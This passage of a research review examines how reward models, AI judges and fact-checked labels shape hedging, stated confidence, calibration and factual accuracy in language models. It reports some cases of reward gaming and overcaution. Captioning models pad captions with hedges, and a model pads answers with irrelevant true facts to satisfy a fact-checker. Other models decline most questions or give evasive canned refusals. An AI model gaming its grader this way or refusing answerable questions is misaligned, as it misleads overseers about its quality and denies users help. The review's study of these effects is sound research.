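*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested the effect of wording alone by adding phrases such as hedges to existing answers without changing their content. Human judges who had a reference answer were almost equally accurate on plain answers (87.3%) and hedged ones (87.0%). AI judges with the same references did worse. GPT-4o accepted 92.7% of GPT-4's correct answers when they were plain and 73.7% when they were hedged, while Llama 3 8B dropped from 95.0% to 47.8%. GPT-4-turbo was an exception and accepted slightly more hedged answers than plain ones.

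The human result may not carry over to ordinary preference labelling, where raters often have no reference answer and may reasonably take a hedge as a sign of error. The results for AI judges apply directly to AI feedback. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, a stronger GPT model beat a weaker one in 58.6% of comparisons, but in only 22.8% after the researchers added hedges to the stronger model's answers. A model trained on such a judge's labels would learn to avoid hedging under any of the algorithms.

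Even a small bias in the labels can have a large effect when optimization is strong. Suppose a reference model hedges a quarter of its answers, and judges prefer the unhedged answer in 55% of otherwise identical pairs. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that preference corresponds to a reward gap of 0.20. At the optimum that PPO-based RLHF and DPO share, the model would still hedge 21% of its answers at $\beta = 1$, but only 4% at $\beta = 0.1$, where optimization is stronger.

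### Hedged answers in reward models

Zhou and colleagues also tested a reward model that the OpenAssistant project trained on those four datasets. It gave plain openings an average score of 4.03, confident ones 0.82 and doubtful ones −1.86. The openings had no answer attached, so the test does not show whether a correct but hedged answer would score lower than a wrong one.

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) ran that test on five reward models, including the OpenAssistant one (DeBERTa in the table) and Skywork-Llama-8B, the top model on RewardBench 2. They put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before some answers and "The answer is" before others. A good reward model should rank a hedged correct answer above an unhedged wrong one, and should rank a wrong answer higher with the hedge than without it. The table's second column is an average over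 four benchmarks, and the last two columns are for MMLU.

| Reward model | Accuracy lost when the correct answer is hedged | Hedged correct answer beats plain wrong answer | Hedged wrong answer beats plain wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 9.4 points | 46.0% | 37.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 30.6 points | 30.9% | 2.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.1 points | 55.6% | 6.1% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 22.6 points | 56.8% | 28.3% |
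| Skywork-Llama-8B | 27.1 points | 46.3% | 2.4% |

The leading model scored the hedged version of a wrong answer higher only 2.4% of the time. The older DeBERTa model loses the least accuracy, but it is close to chance on these tasks and so has little to lose. The bias also depends on the questions. On PlausibleQA, whose wrong options are deliberately believable, the AllenAI model scored the hedged wrong answer higher 62.6% of the time.

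Fein and colleagues removed most of the penalty for hedging without retraining. They calculated the average difference between a reward model's activations for hedged and plain answers, then subtracted that component before computing the score. The loss of accuracy from hedging fell below 2 points in every model, and average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%.

The correction also made the scores depend more on whether the reward model had ranked the answers correctly. On MMLU questions that Skywork-Llama-8B ranked correctly, it preferred the plain version of the correct answer 99.7% of the time before the correction and 65.4% after. On questions it ranked wrongly, the rate fell from 98.6% to 33.7%. The original scores evidently contained some information about the model's uncertainty, which its bias against hedging had masked. Fein and colleagues did not train language models with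 the corrected scores, and they note that the choice of algorithm may also affect how such biases spread.

### Confidence scores attached to answers

Numerical confidence allows a cleaner test, because researchers can change the number without changing the answer. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) added a line such as "Confidence: 9" to the chosen and rejected answers in RewardBench, an earlier test set for reward models. The scores were random numbers, from 7 to 10 for high confidence and from 0 to 3 for low confidence, and a prompt explained the scale.

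When the same answer appeared with a high and a low confidence score, the reward models consistently favoured the version with the high score, even if judges had rejected the answer. Giving the rejected answer a high score and the chosen answer a low one made the models pick the rejected answer much more often. The bias was weaker, but still present, without the prompt that explained the confidence scale.

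A newer test with the confidence labels "low", "medium" and "high" suggests that reward models don't entirely ignore correctness. For each correct answer, Fein and colleagues checked which label the reward model preferred and whether the model had ranked that answer first. The correlation between the two ranged from 0.00 for DeBERTa to 0.35 for Skywork-Llama-8B. Fully removing the directions associated with confidence labels raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in Skywork-Qwen-8B but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in Skywork-Llama-8B. Some of the preference for high confidence is therefore justified, and removing all of it can make calibration worse.

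### Two changes to PPO

Leng and colleagues proposed two ways to keep this bias from reaching the language model. The first, PPO-M, changes the reward model's training data. They fine-tuned an existing reward model on answers with random confidence scores, minimising

$$-\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(y_w,\text{high}) - r_\phi(y_w,\text{low})\big) + \log\sigma\big(r_\phi(y_l,\text{low}) - r_\phi(y_l,\text{high})\big)\Big].$$

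The reward model learns to prefer high confidence on chosen answers and low confidence on rejected ones. PPO itself is unchanged.

The second, PPO-C, keeps the original reward model and changes how the reward is calculated. It removes the stated confidence from the answer, scores what remains as $\hat r$, and then computes

$$r = \hat r + w\,(\hat r - \bar r)(s - 0.5),$$

where $\bar r$ is a running average of recent rewards, $s$ is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, and $w$ is 2. If an answer scores 1 above the average, stating full confidence adds 1 to its reward and stating none subtracts 1. For an answer 1 below the average, these adjustments are reversed.

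Neither method needs to know which answers are true, which makes them easy to apply but ties confidence to what judges prefer. PPO-C's adjustment is also linear in $s$, so the confidence that earns the most reward is always 0 or 1. Rewards based on proper scoring rules avoid this second problem.

Leng and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral-7B from SFT checkpoints on about 20,000 prompts. For PPO-M and PPO-C, a quarter of the single-turn prompts asked for a confidence score. A control was trained on the same prompts with ordinary PPO and the original reward model. The table shows average results across six tests in which the models answered without reasoning first and rated their confidence from 0 to 10.

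| Training | Llama 3: ECE | AUROC | Accuracy | Mistral: ECE | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.426 | 0.551 | 51.5% | 0.396 | 0.550 | 55.2% |
| PPO | 0.411 | 0.545 | 54.1% | 0.401 | 0.540 | 55.7% |
| PPO with confidence prompts | 0.459 | 0.506 | 53.8% | 0.411 | 0.536 | 55.4% |
| PPO-M | 0.375 | 0.556 | 54.4% | 0.327 | 0.516 | 55.7% |
| PPO-C | 0.334 | 0.542 | 53.6% | 0.353 | 0.539 | 55.1% |

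(The ECEs are high partly because one of the tests is GSM8K, on which the models got only about 10% of answers right without reasoning.)

Leng and colleagues' results for Llama 3 don't support their conclusion that ordinary PPO makes calibration worse. Expected calibration error (ECE) was lower after PPO in 9 of 12 comparisons, including a second set of tests in which the model reasoned first. In the table, average confidence (accuracy plus ECE, for an overconfident model) rose by about 1 point, while accuracy rose by 2.6.

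The control is much better evidence that a biased reward model causes overconfidence. On Llama 3, its accuracy and ECE add up to 0.997, so the model must have given its confidence as 10 almost every time, and its AUROC fell nearly to chance. Ordinary PPO gave the model little opportunity to learn this because its prompts never asked for a confidence score. The change was smaller on Mistral, which was trained with a KL penalty five times as strong and a fifth of the learning rate, though the two models also differ in other ways.

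PPO-M used the same prompts and algorithm as the control and differed only in its reward model. Its ECE was 0.084 lower on both Llama 3 and Mistral. But its AUROC was higher than the control's on Llama 3 and lower on Mistral, so most of the drop in ECE seems to come from lower confidence on all answers. On TruthfulQA, for example, the PPO model tended to give a confidence score of 10 and the PPO-M model a score of 9. PPO-C had the lowest ECE on Llama 3 but did not improve AUROC over ordinary PPO.

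Neither PPO-M nor PPO-C harmed chat quality much. On MT-Bench, where a judge rates conversations out of 10, the Llama 3 models scored 8.00 with PPO, 8.05 with PPO-M and 7.87 with PPO-C. Reducing $w$ to 0.5 raised PPO-C's score to 8.03 but lost most of the improvement in calibration.

### Labels or algorithm

The bias toward high confidence also appears with DPO. Leng and colleagues used a DPO-trained Tülu 2 model as a reward model, scoring answers by their log-ratios, and found that it favoured answers with high confidence scores. When they asked the same model questions, its answers expressed high confidence more often than those of its SFT version.

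They then extended PPO-M's idea to DPO, calling the method CDPO. It adds pairs in which the same answer appears with high and low confidence, and trains on them with DPO's usual loss. As a control, they continued DPO on the same answers without confidence scores. Both started from models already trained with DPO. The averages cover the same six tests, again without reasoning. The Llama 3 models come from a different SFT checkpoint than in the PPO experiment.

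| Training | Mistral: ECE | AUROC | Accuracy | Llama 3: ECE | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.396 | 0.550 | 55.2% | 0.523 | 0.523 | 42.7% |
| DPO | 0.395 | 0.553 | 55.7% | 0.498 | 0.532 | 48.7% |
| More DPO, answers only | 0.325 | 0.541 | 56.4% | 0.488 | 0.538 | 49.0% |
| CDPO | 0.264 | 0.609 | 56.4% | 0.329 | 0.579 | 49.6% |

CDPO differs from its control only in the added confidence pairs, since the loss has the same form. These pairs lowered ECE by 0.06 on Mistral and 0.16 on Llama 3. They also raised AUROC on both, so stated confidence became somewhat better at separating correct answers from incorrect ones. Together with the PPO-M results, this is good evidence that labels can change stated confidence under either PPO or DPO.

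The PPO and DPO models for Mistral started from the same SFT checkpoint and ended with similar ECEs, 0.401 and 0.395, but their training data differed, so the similarity does not show that the algorithm is irrelevant. The results also do not explain why the reward models favour high confidence scores. Ordinary preference data seldom contain such scores, so the reward models probably did not learn this bias directly. They may have generalised from assertive answers that were preferred in the training data, or inherited the bias from the language models they were built on.

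None of these studies compares how often PPO, DPO, KTO and ORPO models hedge after training on the same data. Leng and colleagues did not train models with KTO or ORPO, and Zhou and colleagues compared released models. The closest evidence is Janiak and colleagues' count of refusals, which were most common after PPO. But about half of their preference data were safety examples, so those refusals may have had nothing to do with uncertainty about facts.

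### Stated confidence compared with other measures

In 2023, it seemed that asking a tuned model for its confidence could make up for the damage tuning had done to its probabilities. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) tested five RLHF models, including ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B, on three sets of factual questions. When a model gave one answer and a percentage, the percentage had a lower ECE than the model's "conditional probability" in 12 of 15 comparisons. For GPT-4 on TriviaQA, the ECE was 0.024 for the stated percentage and 0.078 for the conditional probability. Asking for several guesses with a probability for each often helped further.

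Most of the models didn't expose their token probabilities, so Tian and colleagues estimated them by sampling ten answers and counting how many agreed in meaning. For those models, the study therefore compared verbalised confidence with semantic confidence, though people often cite the result as evidence that verbalised confidence is better calibrated than token confidence. The advantage of verbalised confidence also varied by model and subject. Claude 1's stated percentages were worse than its sampled estimates on two of the three question sets, and GPT-4's still had an ECE of 0.350 on TruthfulQA.

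The result does not always hold for recent models. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) found that instruction-tuned models answering science questions mostly repeated a few high confidence scores, which did not correlate with accuracy. Reasoning models did slightly better, especially OpenAI's gpt-oss models on difficult questions. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) adds that how researchers compare verbalised and token confidence can affect which looks better, even when the answers are identical.

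A model whose stated confidence is poorly calibrated can still have information about its accuracy. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a well-calibrated estimate of accuracy could be read from the models' internal activations. The direction that encoded this estimate was almost unrelated to the one that controlled stated confidence, with a cosine similarity below 0.04. Steering the stated confidence to match the internal estimate substantially reduced calibration error.

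### Useful hedging and blanket hedging

Making a model express more doubt helps only if the doubt falls on answers that are more likely to be wrong. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. If it declines 20 at random, it gives on average 48 right answers and 32 wrong ones. It makes fewer errors, but a user who receives an answer is no better off, because 60% of the answers are still right. If 16 of the 20 declined answers would have been wrong, it gives 56 right answers and 24 wrong ones, so 70% are right.

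*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) told models the penalty for a wrong answer and let them reply "I don't know". On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o declined up to 20.76% of the questions at the highest penalty. Its error rate fell, but so did its accuracy, which suggests that it declined some questions it could have answered. On 1,273 medical exam questions, none of the 11 models ever declined, even though a penalty of 5 or more made every model's expected reward negative.

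Optimization can also produce too much hedging if the reward favours it. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) trains image-captioning models with GRPO and a judge that compares individual claims. A caption full of words like "possibly" could score well because it makes no definite claim that the judge can mark as false. To prevent this, the method multiplies the reward by about 0.905 for each hedge beyond an allowance, so five extra hedges reduce it to about 61% of its original value. The penalty counts words without checking whether the image is ambiguous, so beyond the allowance it also discourages justified hedging.

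## Factual accuracy when AI feedback or fact-checking supplies the labels

Most of the labels discussed so far record which answer a judge liked better. Developers can instead replace the human judges with a model, or base the labels on checks of an answer's claims against a source. Using a model as the judge has made little measurable difference to accuracy. Fact-checking has reduced errors under both DPO and GRPO, although some of the reduction comes from models declining to answer.

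### Human and AI judges

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) made an early direct comparison of AI and human labels in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. They trained one reward model on human preferences and another on labels from Google's PaLM 2 Large. They used each to train the same small model with a version of REINFORCE, a simpler relative of PPO. Human evaluators preferred the model trained on AI labels to the SFT model 71% of the time for summaries and 63% for helpful dialogue. With human labels, the rates were 73% and 64%.

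Those results measure overall quality, and there is much less evidence on accuracy. When Lee and colleagues read the summaries, they noticed that the model trained on human labels sometimes invented details, such as a post author's age, where the model trained on AI labels did not. They then had people rank summaries of 70 posts for accuracy, coverage and coherence, without knowing which model wrote each one, and found no significant difference. A win rate from 70 comparisons has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, so the test could have missed a moderate difference in either direction.

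Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, replaced human labels only for harmlessness. A model compared pairs of answers using 16 written principles, and its 182,831 labels were combined with 135,296 human labels for helpfulness to train one reward model. The most relevant result here is that the model trained on AI labels was "virtually never evasive". Anthropic's crowdworkers had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests, and models trained on their labels often gave canned answers like "I can't answer that".

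A change of instructions could explain this just as well as a change of judge. The earlier crowdworkers had chosen the more harmless reply and had not been told to mark down evasive ones. The new model also started from SFT on revised answers that were rarely evasive. The paper does not show that AI feedback made the model more truthful. Bai and colleagues included honesty in a test of how well models could judge answers, but their AI labels for training covered only harmlessness.

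They did find that an overconfident judge can distort training. When the judge reasoned before choosing, its probabilities were close to 0% or 100%, and the trained model gave more extreme responses. Limiting the labels to between 40% and 60% worked better. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 60% label corresponds to a reward gap of 0.41 and a 99% label to a gap of 4.6, so the limit greatly weakens the judge's influence.

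AI labels have since become routine, and nearly all of Olmo 3's preference data came from models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, treats an AI judge as a possibly biased stand-in for human preferences. But even a perfect stand-in would reproduce the mistakes of people who had no time to check the facts.

### How checked claims become preference pairs

In a separate paper from their study of stated confidence, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, built DPO labels from fact-checks:

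1. They sampled ten short biographies for each of 296 people, and six answers to each of six questions about 150 medical conditions.
2. GPT-3.5 split each answer into separate claims, such as "Yo-Yo Ma was born in 1951".
3. A small fact-checking model decided whether the relevant Wikipedia article supported each claim. The answer's score was the share of claims with support.
4. For every two answers to the same prompt, the one with the higher score became the chosen answer and the other the rejected one. Ten biographies make 45 pairs, so each of the two subjects yielded about 13,000 pairs, less any ties.

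A second version needs no reference text. GPT-3.5 turns each claim into a question, a base model answers it 20 times, and the claim's score is the share of answers in the largest group that match. Using this semantic confidence as a label can discourage guessing, but it also gives a high score to falsehoods that the model repeats consistently.

The table shows the average numbers of correct and wrong claims per answer for versions of Llama 2 7B. Meta trained the chat version with RLHF on general human preferences.

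| Training | Biographies: correct | Wrong | Medical answers: correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 12.2 | 5.2 | 11.8 | 6.8 |
| Meta's chat version | 19.0 | 6.4 | 9.6 | 5.5 |
| DPO, Wikipedia labels | 17.1 | 2.0 | 12.5 | 3.5 |
| DPO, confidence labels | 11.3 | 2.1 | 11.4 | 4.8 |

The model trained on Wikipedia labels got 10.5% of its biographical claims wrong, compared with 25.2% for the chat version. This comparison is weak evidence about how DPO and RLHF differ, because the first model had specialised in these tasks and the chat version was a general assistant. The last two rows are a better test of the labels, since both models were trained with DPO. Their biographies contained about the same number of errors, but the model trained on Wikipedia labels stated nearly six more correct facts per biography.

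Human raters confirmed the gain for a version based on the first Llama model, whose accuracy rose from 58% after SFT to 85% in biographies and from 66% to 84% in medical answers. The automatic checker showed a similar gain for biographies but overstated the medical one, at 27 points instead of 18.

Ranking whole answers is imprecise because a chosen answer may contain errors. If eight of ten sentences are true in the chosen answer and five of ten are true in the rejected one, ordinary DPO favours two false sentences and penalises five true ones. *Mask-DPO* (2025) addresses this by labelling each sentence and training only on the correct sentences in the chosen answer and the incorrect ones in the rejected answer. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) instead adds true-or-false labels to ordinary preference pairs to correct those in which the preferred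 answer is less factual.

### Why more accurate answers can teach fabrication

Training a model to prefer the most accurate answers available can make it less accurate. In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) gave the base Llama 2 7B model access to retrieved documents, which raised the accuracy of the claims in its biographies from 39.1% to 55.4%. They then trained the model with DPO to prefer these biographies to the ones it wrote from memory. Accuracy fell to 23.5%, with 34.9 wrong claims per biography. When both answers in each pair came from the model's own memory and a fact-checker ranked them, accuracy was 41.6%, with 20.7 wrong claims per biography.

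Lin and colleagues attribute the damage to facts that were new to the model. Suppose a training answer says an obscure composer was born in Lyon in 1874, and the model has no information about her. Training can lower the loss by making the model memorise these two facts, but also by making it more likely to give a specific place and year whenever it lacks that information. The second change also affects its answers about other composers it has no information about. DPO may reinforce this tendency especially strongly if such details distinguish the chosen answer from the rejected one.

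Two other studies support parts of this explanation. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) varied the share of SFT examples that contained new facts. Models learned these examples slowly, and their tendency to give false answers rose linearly as they did. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) found that a model's wrong answers to unfamiliar questions tend to resemble the answers attached to unfamiliar training examples. If those answers are "I don't know", the model can learn to give that response instead. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes related work in which newly learned names became more probable even in unrelated contexts.

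New facts may explain only part of the drop in the *FLAME* experiment. The chosen and rejected answers came from two different set-ups, so DPO could also have learned their differences in style, as it exaggerated differences between teachers in the sycophancy experiments. SFT on the retrieval-based biographies did far less harm. Accuracy was 35.7%, compared with 37.9% after SFT on the model's own biographies.

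### Ordinary and factual labels under DPO

Lin and colleagues then compared the two kinds of label in a general assistant based on Llama 2 70B. For the ordinary pairs, the SFT model rated how well answers followed instructions. For the factual pairs, an automatic checker ranked answers to questions that called for facts. The table shows results for biographies, as well as win rates against the model trained on ordinary pairs, measured on general instructions.

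| Training | Accuracy of claims | Correct claims | Wrong claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 44.7% | 21.1 | 26.8 | 27.1% |
| DPO, ordinary pairs | 42.3% | 24.6 | 35.0 | 50.0% |
| DPO, factual pairs | 47.1% | 19.8 | 23.9 | 40.8% |
| DPO, both | 44.9% | 23.7 | 30.3 | 51.7% |
| SFT partly on own answers, then DPO on both | 47.9% | 25.9 | 28.5 | 51.2% |

Ordinary pairs made the biographies 22% longer and added about eight wrong claims to each. Replacing them with factual pairs removed 11 wrong claims but also about five correct ones, and made the model worse at following instructions. Using both kinds avoided the loss in instruction-following and still gave about five fewer wrong claims than ordinary pairs alone. Changing the SFT data so that the model learned from its own answers to factual questions and from human answers to the rest helped further (last row).

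Whether ordinary DPO made the model less truthful depends on the measure. On a set of factual questions from AlpacaEval, it raised the accuracy of claims from 38.6% to 41.6%, but the number of wrong claims also rose, from 29.0 to 34.6, because the answers were longer. DPO on factual pairs did better on both measures, with 48.2% accuracy and 19.0 wrong claims. Across all three test sets, switching from ordinary to factual pairs raised accuracy by 5 to 7 points with the same algorithm.

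### The same fact-checker with DPO and GRPO

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, used the same fact-checker, VeriScore, for three training methods. VeriScore extracts an answer's claims and checks them against web search results. They started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and first ran SFT on the most accurate of ten sampled answers to each prompt. They then trained the resulting model with either DPO, on pairs of answers with a large gap in accuracy, or GRPO, with VeriScore grading new answers during training. The table shows averages over six sets of questions that call for long answers, and the win rate is against the original model.

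| Training | Accuracy of claims | Correct claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| SFT | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| SFT, then DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| SFT, then GRPO for accuracy | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| SFT, then GRPO for accuracy and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| SFT, then GRPO for accuracy and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |

The paper's main GRPO model includes a relevance reward, but the accuracy-only version is a fairer comparison with DPO. That version beat DPO by only 1.9 points on accuracy and 5.7 on win rate. Adding the relevance reward raised the win rate by another 10.9 points, so most of the main model's advantage in overall quality came from the relevance reward.

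Even these two rewards differ slightly. The DPO pairs rank answers by the share of claims that are correct, while GRPO's reward divides the number of correct claims by one more than the total. An answer whose only claim is true earns 0.5, and one with 50 claims, all true, earns 0.98. This favours detailed answers and may explain some of GRPO's extra correct claims.

The version rewarded for accuracy and detail had the most accurate claims and the lowest win rate, because it padded its answers with true but less relevant statements, a problem a fact-checker can miss. In an early run, a model asked about the immigration lawyer Leon Wildes identified his profession and then recited facts about immigration law.

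Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, found a much larger difference between DPO and GRPO. They used VeriScore to train Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model. According to the paper's introduction, 76.2% of the claims in its long answers were wrong before training, 66.9% after DPO and 51.7% after GRPO. A simpler reward, 1 if a checker found no contradiction with retrieved documents and 0 otherwise, reduced this to 45.8%. Here the change of algorithm accounted for 15 points and the change of reward for 6. (The results section puts the untrained model at 61.9%, so the size of these gains is uncertain.)

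The extra round of SFT in the Llama experiment may explain part of the disagreement, since it gave both methods a more accurate starting point. Neither study ensured that DPO and GRPO moved the model equally far from its reference, which could also affect the gap.

In the Qwen experiment, the simpler reward also preserved general quality better. The model's AlpacaEval score fell by 1.4% with the simpler reward and by 22.8% with VeriScore. Chen, Asai and colleagues argue that a graded score gives models more chances to gain partial credit by changing their style.

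### Rewards for "I don't know"

On short questions, a model can also avoid errors by declining to answer. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested how the reward affects this. It compared a binary and a ternary reward, both of which gave +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. The binary reward also gave −1 for declining, while the ternary reward gave 0.

If a model has a probability $p$ of being right, answering earns $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$ on average under either reward. Declining earns −1 under the binary reward, so guessing is never worse than declining. Under the ternary reward, declining earns 0, so the model should answer only if $p$ is above 0.5.

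For comparison, Wei and colleagues also trained models on labels based on what the original model knew. They sampled 256 answers to each training question and classed the question as unknown if all were wrong. The DPO pairs ranked "I don't know" above a wrong answer for unknown questions, and a right answer above a wrong one for the rest. SFT and one version of GRPO used the same classification. The table shows averages over four sets of factual questions for Llama 3.1 8B with access to retrieved documents. The shares of correct and declined answers for DPO and for GRPO with knowledge labels are calculated from the paper's scores.

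| Training | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| SFT, knowledge labels | 40.1% | 48.8% | 11.1% |
| DPO, knowledge labels | 41.0% | 51.1% | 7.9% |
| Repeated DPO, round 3 | 44.3% | 31.7% | 24.0% |
| Repeated DPO, round 4 | 40.8% | 42.8% | 16.4% |
| GRPO, binary reward | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| GRPO, binary reward with knowledge labels | 50.0% | 38.3% | 11.7% |
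| GRPO, ternary reward | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

Replacing the binary reward with the ternary one, while still training with GRPO, cut wrong answers by 29 points. The model declined to answer far more often, and most of the additional refusals replaced wrong answers, but correct answers also fell by about 8 points.

The paper's main comparison of algorithms reports 51.1% wrong answers for DPO and 18.8% for GRPO with the ternary reward. The gap overstates the effect of the algorithm because the labels also differ. A question that the original model answers correctly only 1% of the time has a 92% chance of producing at least one correct answer in 256 samples. The question then counts as known, so no DPO pair teaches the model to decline it. Under GRPO, the ternary reward favours declining such a question in any group of sampled responses that contains no correct answer.

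GRPO with knowledge labels is a closer comparison for DPO. It gave 13 points fewer wrong answers and 9 points more correct ones than DPO, so the algorithm, or the fresh answers it learned from, probably made a real difference. Switching from those labels to the ternary reward reduced wrong answers by another 19.5 points, but also reduced correct ones by 5.6 points. In this study, changing the reward therefore reduced errors more than changing the algorithm did, but changing the algorithm also increased correct answers.

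In repeated DPO, the researchers built new pairs with the latest model before each round. The fresh data helped at first, and by the third round DPO was as accurate as GRPO with the ternary reward, although it declined fewer questions and made more errors. The fourth round undid much of the progress. The comparison did not equalise the amount of training.

In the Qwen experiment, by contrast, "I don't know" earns a reward of 1, the same as a correct answer, because a refusal contradicts no document. The model's wrong answers to short questions fell from 60.6% to 27.6%. At the optimum with a KL penalty, two answers with equal rewards keep their original odds, so the model should not decline everything. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time, wrongly 55% and declines 5%. Removing the wrong answers leaves 89% correct answers and 11% refusals. If it instead answers correctly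 only 1% of the time and still declines 5%, refusals rise to 83%. A real model can only approximate this on new questions, but Chen, Asai and colleagues report that the Qwen model mostly kept its accuracy when told to make its best guess.

### Errors in automatic labels

A fact-checker that rejects correct answers can make a model too cautious. When Wei and colleagues replaced their language-model checker with simple matching rules, the trained model declined about 96% of questions on one test and got almost none right. They attribute this to the rules' cruder signal. For example, if a model is right 70% of the time but the checker accepts only 60% of its right answers, 42% of its answers earn +1. Under the ternary reward, answering then earns −0.16 on average, so declining scores better.

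Other mistakes favour particular kinds of answer. Lee and colleagues found that the order of the answers influenced AI judges, especially small ones, so they had each pair judged in both orders and averaged the results. The judge in *FLAME* favoured long answers, whereas ranking by the share of correct claims tends to favour short ones, because a single true sentence can score 100%. Both studies that used VeriScore for DPO therefore paired answers of similar length.

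The checkers also make factual mistakes. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* found that false judgements by a reward model can significantly weaken training for factuality. Developers have tried several remedies. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) combines several flawed measures to choose its DPO pairs. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) checks each sentence of a model's reasoning against evidence and adds the result to the reward for a correct final answer. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) avoids searching during training by using a prepared checklist of facts and a separate model that scores truthfulness, so its rewards depend on how reliable both are.

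Most of these studies also use automatic judges to measure their results. The ternary model's advantage held under three different judges, with wrong answers between 18.2% and 20.2% on one test. But agreement among language models is weaker evidence than a human check, because the models may share mistakes. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used different models for training and evaluation but did not have people check their results, citing an estimated cost of $4 per answer.

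## Trials of objectives designed to preserve or restore calibration

Fact-checked labels can make a model's answers more accurate, but they don't teach it how confident to be. Several groups have designed objectives to do this. Some objectives recalibrate a model after preference training, and others reward it for stating probabilities that match how often it is right. They often work well on questions like those in the training data and less well on others.

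Almost all of these objectives use labelled answers to restore calibration instead of preserving the base model's calibration. A model that learns its confidence from labelled answers may not be calibrated on other kinds of questions, whereas an objective that preserved calibration should do so even on questions without known answers. None of the trials below starts with a well-calibrated model and shows that it stays calibrated after preference optimization.

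### Fine-tuning on the correct option

Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, attribute the loss of calibration to preference collapse. If 70% of judges prefer one answer to another, a model that matched them would give the first answer 70% of the probability the two answers share. DPO and PPO-based RLHF typically push that share higher. Xiao and colleagues argue that tuned models likewise put nearly all their probability on one option in multiple-choice questions, whether or not it is correct. This fits the formula for the optimum that PPO and DPO share. Their main experiments show that tuned models are overconfident, but do not show that the models with the worst collapse on preference pairs are the most overconfident on multiple-choice questions.

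They also ask when a tuned model can regain calibration without losing accuracy. In their account, this depends on a threshold, the highest accuracy a model can reach with an ECE of zero. Models below it are "calibratable", meaning they can become perfectly calibrated at their current accuracy, while for models above it some miscalibration is unavoidable.

Xiao and colleagues leave finding this threshold as an open problem. It can't be derived from the definition of ECE alone, because a highly accurate model can still be calibrated. For example, a model that gets 83% of questions right and gives every chosen option a confidence of 83% has an ECE of zero. The threshold makes more sense as a description of what fine-tuning a particular model can achieve.

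For calibratable models, they propose calibration-aware fine-tuning. The version they report is ordinary SFT on the letter of the correct option; adding a term that penalises calibration error gave similar results. The training data were 3,000 questions from MMLU, medical entrance exams and elementary science tests. The table shows results for the DPO-tuned Tülu 3 model, based on Llama 3.1 8B. It was tested on new questions from the same sources and on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions not used in training. Confidence is the probability the model gives to the letter it chooses.

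| Treatment | Familiar sources: accuracy | ECE | ARC-Challenge: accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.3% | 0.195 | 78.1% | 0.121 |
| Temperature scaling | 62.3% | 0.113 | 78.1% | 0.068 |
| Calibration-aware fine-tuning | 64.1% | 0.024 | 80.0% | 0.069 |
| The same, with question text and calibration term | 83.4% | 0.090 | 79.9% | 0.081 |

The version in the last row also learns to predict the text of the questions. It gained 21 points of accuracy on the familiar sources but only 2 on ARC, so most of what it learned seems specific to those sources.

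Calibration-aware fine-tuning had a much lower ECE than temperature scaling on questions from familiar sources, but the two methods tied on ARC. Of the four models that Xiao and colleagues tested, fine-tuning had a clearly lower ECE on ARC in two and a higher one in Vicuna-7B. On the familiar sources, temperature scaling had the lower classwise ECE, which assesses the model's confidence in every option, in all four models.

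Temperature scaling may compare better with fine-tuning than these results suggest. In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), several of the same researchers fitted a temperature of 2.18 to the Tülu 3 model on a similar mix of questions. This gave an ECE of 0.022, about as low as fine-tuning had achieved in the earlier paper. The temperature is close to the 2.5 that repaired the calibration of an Anthropic model in 2022. When the researchers ran calibration-aware fine-tuning again, at 20 times the original learning rate and with a calibration term, the ECE on familiar questions was about 0.24, so the method evidently depends on careful settings.

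Restoring calibration did little harm to chat quality. The Tülu model's scores rose slightly, from 21.4% to 22.6% on AlpacaEval and from 44.6% to 45.0% on Arena-Hard. In both tests a judge compares answers to open-ended requests, but neither test measures confidence. Xiao and colleagues leave calibration in free-form answers to future work.

### A temperature learned during training

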